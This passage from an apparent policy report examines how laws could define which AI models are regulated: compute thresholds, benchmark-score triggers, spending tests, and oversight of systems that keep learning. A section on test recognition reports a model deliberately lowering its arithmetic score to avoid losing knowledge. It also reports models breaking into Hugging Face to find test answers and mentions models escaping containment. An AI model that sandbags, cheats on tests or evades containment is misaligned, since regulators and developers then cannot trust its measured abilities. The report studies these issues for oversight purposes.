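There is little sign so far that the Commission has used its power to designate. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on alerts from its scientific panel until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026. The panel has since contributed questions to the requests for information that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic about models escaping containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes those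 requests and the panel's plans but mentions no designation.

Finding a strong model that nobody has declared takes staff. The unit that evaluates models under the EU AI Act has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It is most likely to look first at companies it already knows.

### Turning test results into one number

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, shows what an official test could look like. It combines several public benchmarks into one score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of results along which models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so this combination is a rough measure of general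 ability.

Using results from more than 30 models, they gave each of four benchmarks a weight:

| Benchmark | Content | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | Difficult expert-level questions | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | A broad multiple-choice exam | 2.60 |
| MATH-level-5 | Hard mathematics problems | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 |

The regulator calculates a model's score by multiplying the model's share of right answers on each of the four benchmarks by that benchmark's weight, adding the results and subtracting 5.25. The threshold is the score of a reference model chosen by the regulator. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an example, which gives a threshold of 0.99. A model with 50 per cent on GPQA-diamond, 70 on MMLU-Pro, 60 on MATH-level-5 and 90 on HumanEval would score about 1.37, so the law would cover it.

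To save money, developers would run the tests in steps. A model that scored below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing. The others would go on to the science and mathematics questions, and only those that did well enough would take the more expensive tests of programming and carrying out long tasks. The percentages are illustrative too.

Every six months, the regulator would replace benchmarks that had become too easy and adjust the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark too easy when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, and they thought HumanEval might already be useless for comparing leading models in May 2025. A higher threshold would remove some older models from the category. This is right for a law meant to track the frontier, but not for one meant to cover models that can help with a cyberattack, because the older models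 can still do so.

The score also measures general ability rather than danger. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding questions would not help assess biological capabilities. A model that only designed proteins could score almost nothing on their four benchmarks and still help someone make a weapon.

### Dangerous abilities in developers' frameworks

Developers have had more practice than legislators at naming dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rated a model "High" for biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then had to have safeguards in place before releasing the model. A more serious category, "Critical", also required safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used a similar idea, called critical capability levels.

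None of these definitions includes a test score. Staff run many tests, consult experts and decide whether the results together show that the model has the named ability. That decision can be very uncertain. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule this out.

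SB 53 gives such thresholds some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks, but a company with only small models does not need a framework.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, define frontier models. After consulting the private sector, CAISI would base its definition on the capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, and update it regularly. Two equally capable models would then be subject to the same duties even if one had used far less compute. The proposal does not specify the capabilities, the tests, or who would test models from companies that no regulator is watching. These questions are hard, and leaving them to specialists who can revise their answers seems better than writing the answers into a statute.

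Consulting the companies is necessary, because they have most of the expertise, but it also gives them influence over which of their models the law covers. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the EU already enforces its rules using definitions that depend partly on the companies' own criteria.

### Objections to using tests as the trigger

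Under a capability trigger, a developer has to test its model to learn whether the law requires it to test its model. The stepwise method mostly solves this problem, because cheap tests can show which developers need to run the expensive ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days. Six benchmarks within that limit would cost at most $6,000 in computing fees, less than 1 per cent of the roughly $700,000 that a training run of 10^24 operations costs at Clark's prices. But the cheap tests measure general ability, and testing properly whether a model can help with biological weapons takes experts and much more time. A law would also have to make companies run the cheap tests even if they currently have no reason to contact a regulator.

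A model's measured capability depends on how hard the testers try to elicit it. In AISI's hacking tests, a higher token limit raised the longest task that a model could reliably complete from about 2 hours to about 14. A law covering any model that could reliably complete an 8-hour task would cover this one only if testers used the higher limit.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would have the regulator prescribe the test procedure, including the form of the prompts, the number of runs and the tools. They only want to compare models under the same conditions, so they do not need to measure a model's best possible performance. This works when the trigger is a score or a comparison with the best models, but not when it is a specific dangerous capability, because a criminal is not limited to the prescribed procedure. In that case, testers have to assume a realistic attacker's budget and tools, and revise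 the assumption as computing gets cheaper.

They also propose that the regulator's result should prevail if it is substantially better than the developer's and was obtained with the methods the developer says it used. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to run its own evaluations, so this is feasible for the models its staff have time to examine. Martino Lena adds that developers should have to disclose choices such as what they accept as conclusive evidence and when they stop testing. A second tester could then see which choices produced a low score.

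Developers also need to know their duties before training starts, when a model has no test scores. They can forecast scores from smaller training runs, and the Commission already accepts forecasts from developers that want an exemption. But forecasts are less reliable for a single dangerous ability than for average performance. A law could avoid some of this problem by starting duties at different times. It could use planned compute to determine who must protect a model's weights during training, and a test of the finished model to determine who must do a full risk assessment. A small model with a dangerous ability would still be trained without the extra protection.

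A developer might deliberately make its model do badly on the tests. In the example above, a model with a score of 1.37 could lose 12 points on GPQA-diamond and drop to about 0.98, just under the threshold. The stepwise method makes cheating even easier. If the model's result on MMLU-Pro fell from 70 to 64 per cent, testing would stop at the first step, and the developer would never have to calculate the combined score, which would still be above the threshold at 1.21.

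Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that customers will take a low score as a sign of a bad model. They would also forbid training on the test questions, look for suspicious patterns in the results and rely on whistleblowers. A regulator could keep some questions secret. Reputation is a good deterrent when a company advertises its results on these benchmarks, but not when it uses the model only internally. The regulator could close the gap in the stepwise method by requiring all the tests for a random sample of low-scoring models.

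Al Ramiah and colleagues give a different reason for keeping compute as the main trigger, which is that nobody can test for a danger that nobody has thought of. A large training run attracts attention whatever the model can do. This is a good argument for keeping a compute threshold, but it doesn't help with small models, which would fall below the threshold whether or not anyone had thought of the danger.

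### Models that recognise tests

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. They were already fairly good at this a year earlier. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) compared records of tests with records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, against about 92 per cent for people.

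A model's ability to recognise a test matters more if the model also has a reason to change its score. Recognition alone does not help it answer a chemistry question, and need not stop it from answering correctly. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in arithmetic fell from 99 per cent under ordinary conditions to 34 per cent when it had read that a score above 50 per cent would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. A capability trigger also attaches consequences to a high score, and a model could learn about them from the published law.

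Scores can also be too high, for example when a model cheats. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently looking for the answers to their test. Under a capability trigger, a score that is too high leads to an unnecessary risk assessment. That is less serious than a score that is too low, which can leave a dangerous model unassessed.

Testers can fine-tune a copy of the model on correct answers, which makes it harder for the model to hold back. They can also make tests look more like ordinary use, or compare results on related tasks for unexplained differences. None of this can prove that an ability is absent. A legislature could therefore apply duties unless the developer shows good evidence that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic reasoned roughly this way about Claude Opus 4. Under such a rule, a low score would help the developer less if there were signs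 that the model had recognised the test. The drawback is that the law would cover a larger number of harmless models, and that number will grow if models get better at recognising tests.

### How SB 53 would judge a new definition

Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code sets criteria for the yearly review of SB 53's definitions. Among other things, the California Department of Technology must consider whether people can tell before they train or deploy a model that the law will cover them, how simple it is to decide, and whether outsiders can check the answer. The department stopped taking public comments for the first review on 1 June 2026.

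| Trigger | Knowable in advance? | Simple? | Checkable by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the training plan | Usually, but not when several companies train a model | Only with company or cloud records |
| Test score | Before release, but only as a forecast before training | Yes, if the regulator prescribes the test | Yes, for a model they can use |
| Named dangerous ability | Before release, if experts agree | No | Partly, since some tests need sensitive material |
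| Closeness to the best models | Only roughly, because rivals' models set the level | Only once the regulator has chosen a reference model | Yes, for models they can use |
| Low compute line, then a test | The duty to test is, but the result is not | Fairly | The test is, but the compute needs records |

Training compute is the simplest trigger and the easiest to know in advance, though outsiders can check a test score more easily, at least for public models. Anyone who can use Claude can give it exam questions, but outsiders cannot check what McCandlish wrote about its training compute.

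A capability trigger can meet part of the requirement for advance knowledge, which covers decisions to "train or deploy" a model. A developer that tests a finished model knows before release whether it has reached a given score, but the test comes too late to help it decide whether to start the training run.

A greater obstacle is that the section also directs the Department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That favours a comparison with the best models. To also cover models trained with little compute that have the dangerous abilities the best models had a year earlier, the legislature would probably need to change the law's aim as well as its wording.

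A trigger that combines compute and capability can be narrower or wider than a compute threshold alone, depending on how it joins the two tests. If a model must meet both, as in the filter that Heim and Koessler propose, the law exempts weak large models but leaves strong small ones unexamined. If meeting either test is enough, the law can cover strong small models, but someone has to find them. The AI Act uses parts of both approaches, exempting weak models above its compute threshold and letting the Commission designate strong ones below it.

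A low compute threshold could help identify which models to test. Suppose a law required any developer that trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^24 operations to run a few cheap tests, and imposed heavier duties only on models with high scores. Most developers would spend a few thousand dollars and some staff time. The law would cover many models that American state laws do not, without treating them all as dangerous. It would still miss Byrnes's hypothetical system, which might need only 5 × 10^21 operations, and models with a narrow but dangerous skill that the cheap tests did not detect. For language models built with today's methods, this is the most promising of these designs, because compute works better for selecting models to test and test scores work better for deciding which models need heavier duties.

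### Abilities gained after release

For systems that learn in use, a capability trigger has one clear advantage over any compute threshold because it can cover an ability that came from saved notes or very little training. But it can do so only if someone tests the system after it has gained the ability. According to Recital 111 of the AI Act, a model's full range of capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market".

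Suppose duties begin at 60 per cent on a hacking test, and an assistant scores 50 per cent at release and then gains 2 points a month. It reaches the threshold after five months. If its developer tested it only before release, the official result is still 50 per cent a year later, when the assistant would score 74. A second test at six months would detect the crossing one month late. With tests every six months, an ability gained just after one test could go unnoticed for nearly six months.

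A regulator can allow for growth between tests by acting on a lower score. Google DeepMind's framework did this through early-warning tests, with an alert level meant to be reached before the dangerous ability. In the example, six months of learning adds 12 points, so the alert level would be 48 per cent, and the assistant would have reached it at release. This method works only if progress is steady. Agents that learn through notes have changed abruptly after particular incidents, and no alert level can allow for a jump of unknown size.

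The repeated test also has to include the assistant's saved notes, or the score may be 50 per cent every time. If customers have separate copies that learn, one copy may cross the threshold while the rest stay well below it.

For systems that learn after release, a named ability or a fixed score is a better trigger than closeness to the best models. If the best models gained 3 points a month on the same hacking test while the assistant gained 2, the assistant would fall further behind even as it became dangerous. A law that covered only models close to the best would never apply to it, however often anyone tested it.

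The EU's law already allows a model to enter the category late. The Commission can designate one at any time, and a developer with an exemption must notify it again if the facts behind the exemption change substantially. If the Commission added a test score to the Act's criteria, a developer would have to report a model within two weeks of when it reached that score or when it became known that it would. A developer that never repeated the test could miss the deadline without knowing it, and the Commission would have no new result showing that the model had reached the score.

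## Rules that attach to the developer instead of the model

Compute thresholds and capability triggers both classify models, so a regulator has to know which model it is dealing with, and when that model last changed, before it can say whether any duties apply. Developer-based regulation, also called entity-based regulation, imposes duties on a company based on its size, spending or activities. Those duties can cover everything the company builds, including updates and unreleased models.

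### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), proposes that duties begin when a company spends a large amount on AI research and development. Its sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on it in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier. Dean Ball now works for one of them, OpenAI, according to the contributor list in the report by Ziosi and colleagues.

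They argue that companies change more slowly than models do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, which California's legislature had just approved. Legislators could easily have predicted that OpenAI would still be at the frontier, but not that it would release such a model.

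A spending rule also avoids some questions about how to count compute. If a model learns continuously, a legislature could count all the compute that runs it as training, but the threshold would then cover so many models that crossing it would be weak evidence of ability. If a regulated model discovers a better training method and its developer uses that method to train a small model, a compute rule also has to specify whether the small model inherits the duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to capability triggers because a company whose duties begin when it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one.

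One argument for regulating developers is based on a comparison between AI companies and banks. American regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it is made. They supervise many financial institutions as whole organizations, because a failure in a bank's own processes can quickly make a safe product risky. A model that keeps learning after release is more like a bank's product than a drug.

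Some risks don't come from any single model. A spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's security. A developer could run dozens of small models together, each below the compute threshold. A company might also have a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of pathogens and a much weaker model that has some, and the two could be dangerous together even if neither is alone.

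The proposal's approach to reporting is its most useful part for systems that keep learning. A covered company might have to disclose regularly any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in the models it was training, storing or using. It would also disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether or not it called the result a new model. A company that updates its model every five hours, as Cursor does, would not have to work out which update was "substantial". Because such a rule covers dangerous behaviour that has not yet injured anyone, it might also have made OpenAI report the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53's harm conditions appear to have excluded.

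A spending rule needs definitions too. The sample clause counts only research on models trained on "extensive, diverse datasets" and meant to match or exceed typical human abilities. A company building a system that learns from very little data could argue that its dataset is not extensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording only as an illustration, and a legislature could leave out the phrase about datasets.

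A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries to keep each one below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

### Revenue and compute together

California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold for the model with a revenue threshold for the developer. A company is a "large frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue of affiliates counts toward the total (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so a small laboratory owned by a car maker could meet the revenue threshold through the car maker's sales.

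According to a California Assembly analysis from mid-2025, a committee added a revenue condition of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September the figure was $500 million, and the bill no longer covered foundation models below the compute threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists both among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. A company has to meet both the revenue and compute conditions, so the revenue test only narrows the law and cannot extend it to a rich company whose models all stay below 10^26.

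A revenue test also takes effect late. A start-up whose sales grew from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as a large developer until January 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause applies sooner because it includes planned spending.

California could cover well-funded developers that have little revenue without changing the purpose of SB 53. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep the "large frontier developer" category aimed at "well-resourced" frontier developers. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no customers is well resourced in any ordinary sense, so the Department could recommend a spending test as an alternative to the revenue test. The laboratory would still have to cross the compute threshold.

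New York first defined large developers partly by their spending. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer was one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. The spending condition made a difference only for companies that distilled frontier models, because an ordinary frontier model already had to cost more than $100 million in compute. A company that spent $6 million on each model it distilled from a rival's would have had no duties until it had made 17 such models.

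The bill also counted only the final training run, at average cloud prices, and not research or failed experiments. It would not have covered a company that spent $1 billion searching for an efficient method and $1 million using it. New York's 2026 amendment replaced the spending condition with California's revenue condition, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A laboratory with no revenue that spends $150 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have been a large developer under the original text, but now has only the lighter duties.

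The amendment did add one duty that applies to the company itself. Under the New York State Senate text, a large developer must file a statement every two years identifying its owners and contacts, and must pay a share of the cost of supervision. But a company with no model above the compute threshold doesn't have to file.

Michigan's House Bill 4668, from 2025, goes further towards a pure spending rule. It has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The Michigan House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025) describes the $5 million as the market price of the model's computing power. At Clark's 2024 prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below the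 EU's threshold and far below California's.

### Three developers

Three invented developers show how much the choice of condition matters.

- A large laboratory has $10 billion in revenue and spends $5 billion a year on research. Better algorithms let it train its best model with only 5 × 10^25 operations.
- A research laboratory has $3 billion from investors and no revenue. It spends $1.2 billion a year, including $500 million on rented chips, and trains a sample-efficient learner with 10^23 operations. Safe Superintelligence has a similar aim, though little is known about its spending.
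- A small team downloads an open-weight model and spends $200,000 adapting it to find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

The compute condition in the table counts all the operations a company uses to develop AI in a year, with an illustrative threshold of 5 × 10^26.

| Condition | Large laboratory | Research laboratory | Small team |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as written | Only if it has another model above 10^26, and mainly for that model | No | No |
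| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No |
| Research spending above $1 billion a year | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total compute above 5 × 10^26 operations a year | Yes | Yes | No |

Any of the three size conditions would cover the large laboratory if the law did not also require a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The duties would also have to apply to all its models, whereas SB 53's safety framework could leave out the efficient one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a compromise in which training one model above 10^26 operations would bring a company under the law, and the duties would then extend to its other activities. That would work for the large laboratory if it had trained such a model.

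A revenue threshold does not cover the research laboratory, and a research spending threshold covers it only because it is using up its money quickly. If it spread its $3 billion over five years, it would spend $600 million a year and fall below the spending threshold. Lowering that threshold to $500 million would cover the laboratory at either rate, but would also cover more companies.

A rule based on total compute would cover the research laboratory, because developing a method can take far more computation than training the final model. At $2 an hour, $500 million rents 250 million chip-hours, which by Clark's calculation is about 7 × 10^26 operations, some 7,000 times as many as the finished model needed. The rule would have to count compute used rather than chips owned, because the laboratory rents its chips and a cloud company may own many without developing any AI. Officials could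 check the total against cloud companies' billing records, which is easier than working out which operations went into which model. But if the laboratory spread its spending over five years and cut its compute in proportion, it would use about 3.6 × 10^26 operations a year, and this condition would not cover it either.

No condition based on size covers small teams unless the threshold is so low that it also covers an enormous number of ordinary businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. The two recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models.

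A developer-based rule could still affect the team indirectly, through the company that released the weights. The rule could require that company to test, before release, what a skilled group could do with the model and $200,000. This would help only if the company were large enough to be covered and within the legislature's jurisdiction. Moonshot, whose open model Cursor adapted, is in China and might fall outside that jurisdiction.

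### Changes that happen in users' hands

Wilf-Townsend sees a different weakness, which is that developer-based rules mostly govern what a company does while it builds a model. If the important changes happen later, through use, a company could follow every rule and still supply a system that becomes dangerous while a customer is using it. He thinks there are other good reasons to regulate companies, but that continual learning could make such rules less effective.

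He also suggests in reply that regulators could govern how developers allow their models to change. A developer decides whether a model's weights can change after release, which parts of the network can change, and whether customers can switch learning on. It can limit what an agent saves in its notes and keep earlier copies to restore. A rule could require the developer to justify these choices before release and show that the model still refuses harmful requests after a realistic period of learning.

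This is a good reply where the developer hosts the model, but it assumes that the developer can predict which kinds of learning are safe. Wilf-Townsend asks whether it will be possible to permit some changes and prevent others. Sorting the training data won't be enough, since training on even everyday instructions weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments. A developer can limit how much a model changes, and keep the ability to undo those changes, more reliably than it can predict what the model will learn.

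The developer of an open-weight model makes its last effective choice when it publishes the weights. Goemans and colleagues note that developer-based governance works poorly for open-weight models and when responsibility is divided among many parties. They regard this form of governance as a foundation for other rules, such as duties on companies that build unusually capable systems from someone else's model.

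### The burden on smaller companies

A high spending threshold exempts start-ups, which Ball and Ramakrishnan count among its main advantages. It also lets a regulator with few technical staff concentrate on a few companies. For the same reason, Anthropic's proposal for a threshold of 10^25 operations includes revenue and spending conditions.

Small companies may still bear some of the cost. Brookings reports that some venture capital investors fear that customers and investors may come to expect start-ups to provide the same safety documents that the law requires from large developers. It also reports a concern that companies will arrange their operations to stay below $500 million in revenue. Many seem unlikely to do so, because few companies would give up sales to avoid publishing a safety framework. Even running hacking tests on a new version every five hours, which SB 53 does not require,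 would cost only about $6 million a year, or 1.2 per cent of $500 million.

The burden depends more on what the duties are. Goemans and colleagues warn that licences or other entry requirements could protect established companies from competition, and that internal safety procedures can turn into box-ticking. Reporting and disclosure duties are less likely to shield established companies, but they can also turn into box-ticking. The US executive branch is also considering an industry body that would write binding rules for all frontier developers under a government supervisor, according to Lawfare. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would be stifling. The body would also need a definition of a frontier developer, and one based on a compute threshold for each model would exclude the research laboratory.

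No revenue or spending threshold can both spare small companies and catch every dangerous model. A legislature could reduce this conflict by exempting small companies from frameworks and audits but still requiring them to run a few cheap capability tests. A small team that adapted a model would then have to test it, though a regulator would be unlikely to find the team if it did not.

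## Oversight that continues while the system learns

Most duties in current laws apply when a developer releases a model. The developer tests it, reports the results and repeats the work for the next version. That schedule works poorly for a system that changes every day, whichever threshold brought the system under the law. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel suggests that governments inspect the companies that provide models every month or quarter. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limits on drift, logs of what a model has learned, and a separation between the parts of a system that may change and the parts that may not. Another method, which developers already use, is to give each update to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

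| Mechanism | Measurement | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection on a calendar | What the system can and will do on the day | The inspectors |
| Drift limit | Difference in test results since the last full assessment | The developer, though a regulator can keep some test questions secret |
| Update log | What the system trained on, and when | The developer, with access for an auditor |
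| Staged release | Failures and complaints among the first users | The developer |
| Fixed and changeable parts | Whether the fixed parts are unaltered and still work | The developer, with a fingerprint of the files for the regulator |

### Inspections on a calendar

For each inspection, testers copy the current system with its saved notes, switch learning off and run the same tests as last time. If a dangerous ability is equally likely to appear on any day, they find it on average half an interval after it appears, which is 15 days for monthly inspections and about 45 for quarterly ones. If a company updates its model every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, monthly inspections cover one of the 144 versions it releases in a month.

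A developer that knows the date can restore a milder version the day before. To prevent this, inspectors could arrive on a random day in each month. The average delay then depends on the gap G between two visits:

average delay = (mean of G²) / (2 × mean of G)

The gap still averages 30 days but now has a variance of 150, so the surprise timing lengthens the average delay by two and a half days, to (900 + 150) / 60 = 17.5 days.

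Monthly testing is cheap compared with testing every version. A full set of AISI's hacking exercises costs about $3,550, so running it monthly would cost less than $43,000 a year, compared with $6.2 million for running it every five hours. Customers' private copies are harder to check. If one in a hundred has become dangerous, inspectors who test 100 copies at random have a 37 per cent chance of missing every dangerous one. They would need to test about 300 to cut that chance to 5 per cent.

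### Drift limits

Under a drift limit, the developer runs a short set of tests after each update and must do a full assessment when the results have moved too far from those of the version that last passed one. Comparing each update only with the previous one could miss small changes that add up.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would keep a model within a measurable distance of its assessed state but does not choose the measure. One obvious candidate, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities that two versions give to each possible answer:

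D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of answer x in the assessed version and q(x) is its probability in the current one. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is a dangerous request, and the model's chance of refusing it falls from 99 to 50 per cent. D is about 0.64 on those prompts but only 0.0006 averaged over all prompts. If the share of answers that open with a greeting also falls from 60 to 40 per cent, that harmless change adds about 0.08 to the average, more than a hundred times as much as the drop in refusals.

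A limit based on tests of particular behaviours works better, but the tests need to be large. If a model complies with 10 per cent of harmful requests, a test of 288 such requests, the number Cao and colleagues used, has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. A limit of 2 points would cause frequent false alarms. Cutting the margin to 1 point takes about 3,500 requests.

People outside the developer can find new ways to get more out of a released model. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch leaderboards, code repositories and social media for these methods, and test the model again when one appears. A drift limit would not detect such a discovery, because the model itself has not changed.

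A developer could defeat the limit by training on the test questions, so the regulator should keep some of them secret. As with inspections, the tests have to run on a copy with learning switched off. The Initiative hopes that developers will eventually inspect a model's internal mechanisms instead, for example by tracking the 50 or so features that produce its refusals across every batch of updates. That could reveal decay before the model's answers change. The tools do not exist yet, and developers could monitor the wrong part of the model. Cao and colleagues' probe, for instance, still detected harmful requests in models that refused them less often.

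### Update logs

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a log designed to verify that AI companies had slowed their research, but the log also suits systems that learn in use. A company records every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the user, the model and the amount of data. For each use of a model, it also records whether the session feeds into later training. It might publish the totals every two weeks for an outside auditor to check. In one of the paper's examples, the company uses 2 per cent of its compute for customer sessions that it then trains on.

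To track drift, a regulator would also need records of the version each update started from, the sessions it used and the tests it passed, along with a stored copy of the resulting weights. After an accident, investigators could then work out whether the harmful behaviour came from the original training or from what the system learned in use, and which update to reverse.

A company could evade the log by mislabelling its training or by training on chips the log doesn't cover. Dean and Larsen think a determined company could cheat their basic version, and estimate that stricter auditing would keep the error to about 6 per cent. That is accurate enough to show how a company divides its compute, but an update far too small to detect at that accuracy can still weaken a model's refusals. The log also leaves out the text of sessions from customers whose contracts forbid the provider to keep it.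 The provider presumably does not train on those sessions, but an agent may still save lessons from them in notes on the customer's machines.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer sends an update to perhaps 1 per cent of users, compares their sessions with everyone else's, and then extends the update or restores the earlier version. Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day and the update causes a serious failure in one session in 100,000. The test group has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure on the first day and 95 per cent within three days. If the company replaces its model every five hours, the chance is only 19 per cent for each version, so it will usually replace a version before a rare failure appears in the test group.

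Developers can restore the old weights only after someone notices the failure, and users' complaints are a poor guide to misuse. Restoring the weights does not undo a break-in or take back dangerous instructions the system has already given. It also leaves in place any notes that agents saved while the bad version was running.

EU law is unclear about such trials. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market but not testing "in real-world conditions". The Act gives high-risk systems a regulated route for such tests, but general-purpose models seem to have none. If a trial on 1 per cent of users counts as placing the update on the market, developers have less reason to run one. If it counts as research, a developer could keep a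 model in "preview" for months and delay its duties under the Act.

### Fixed and changeable parts

The last idea is to keep safety behaviour in parts of the system that learning cannot alter. This is difficult inside a network because the same weights produce both abilities and refusals. Cao and colleagues found that an adapter can weaken refusals even though it leaves the original weights unchanged. This happens because the answer depends on both the original weights and the adapter's.

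A separate filter that screens requests and answers but never learns from users is easier to protect. The developer can give the regulator a cryptographic hash of the filter, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes controls inside a model, while controls in the surrounding platform can survive. But a filter that never changes will become less effective as users find new ways to phrase requests and the model gains abilities that the filter's designers did not expect. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave the filter out.

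### Medical devices that change by plan

American law already allows a regulator to approve changes to software before they happen. Since 2022 it has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. Under the agency's guidance for devices that use AI, the plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned changes, including whether they will happen automatically and whether every device will change in the same way;
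- a protocol for making them, which sets out where new data will come from, how the maker will retrain the software, which test results a new version must reach and how the update will get to users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. A significant change outside the plan still needs the agency's approval.

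In a 2019 discussion paper, published while it was developing the idea, the FDA gave the example of intensive care software that monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the software on new patient data to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. A version that meets those targets in testing can go straight to hospitals. If the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker must return to the FDA before adding that claim, because the plan didn't cover prediction.

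The plan works because the maker knows what the software is for and can measure whether it has improved. The FDA expects the changes to be specific enough to test, so a plan does not permit a device to learn whatever it can.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include some medical devices and software that screens job applicants. The provider must assess such a system before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

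Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 of the Act describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". According to CERRE, the changes must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A separate article requires providers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs shape what it learns next.

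CERRE shows how a change can follow the plan and still cause harm. A hospital uses several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses those risk scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm about the patient after the operation. The first system's vendor retrains it on newer patients under a declared plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people, so it probably needs no new assessment. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system's warnings may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

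A provider can avoid repeated assessments by covering many kinds of change in the first one, but it then has to justify each kind. CERRE wants the Commission to publish examples of changes that do and do not require a new assessment, as EU guidance on medical devices does. There is little experience with applying the rule because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to late 2027 or 2028.

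### Whether a general-purpose model can have a plan

The developer of a system like Sutskever's "superintelligent 15-year-old" can't list what it will learn, the way the maker of a heart monitor can promise fewer false alarms, because the reason to build it is that it can learn unexpected things. The EU's method for judging a changed system is to compare it with an assessed baseline. CERRE concludes that this method does not apply in the same way to general-purpose systems, because they have no first assessment against a defined purpose. An agent might also start doing a high-risk task, such as ranking job applicants, that nobody deployed it to do.

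Both precedents apply better to narrow products built on general models. Cursor, for example, could declare that it will retrain its Tab model on accepted and rejected suggestions, that it expects Tab to time its suggestions better and have more of them accepted, and that Tab must not get better at writing attacks on software.

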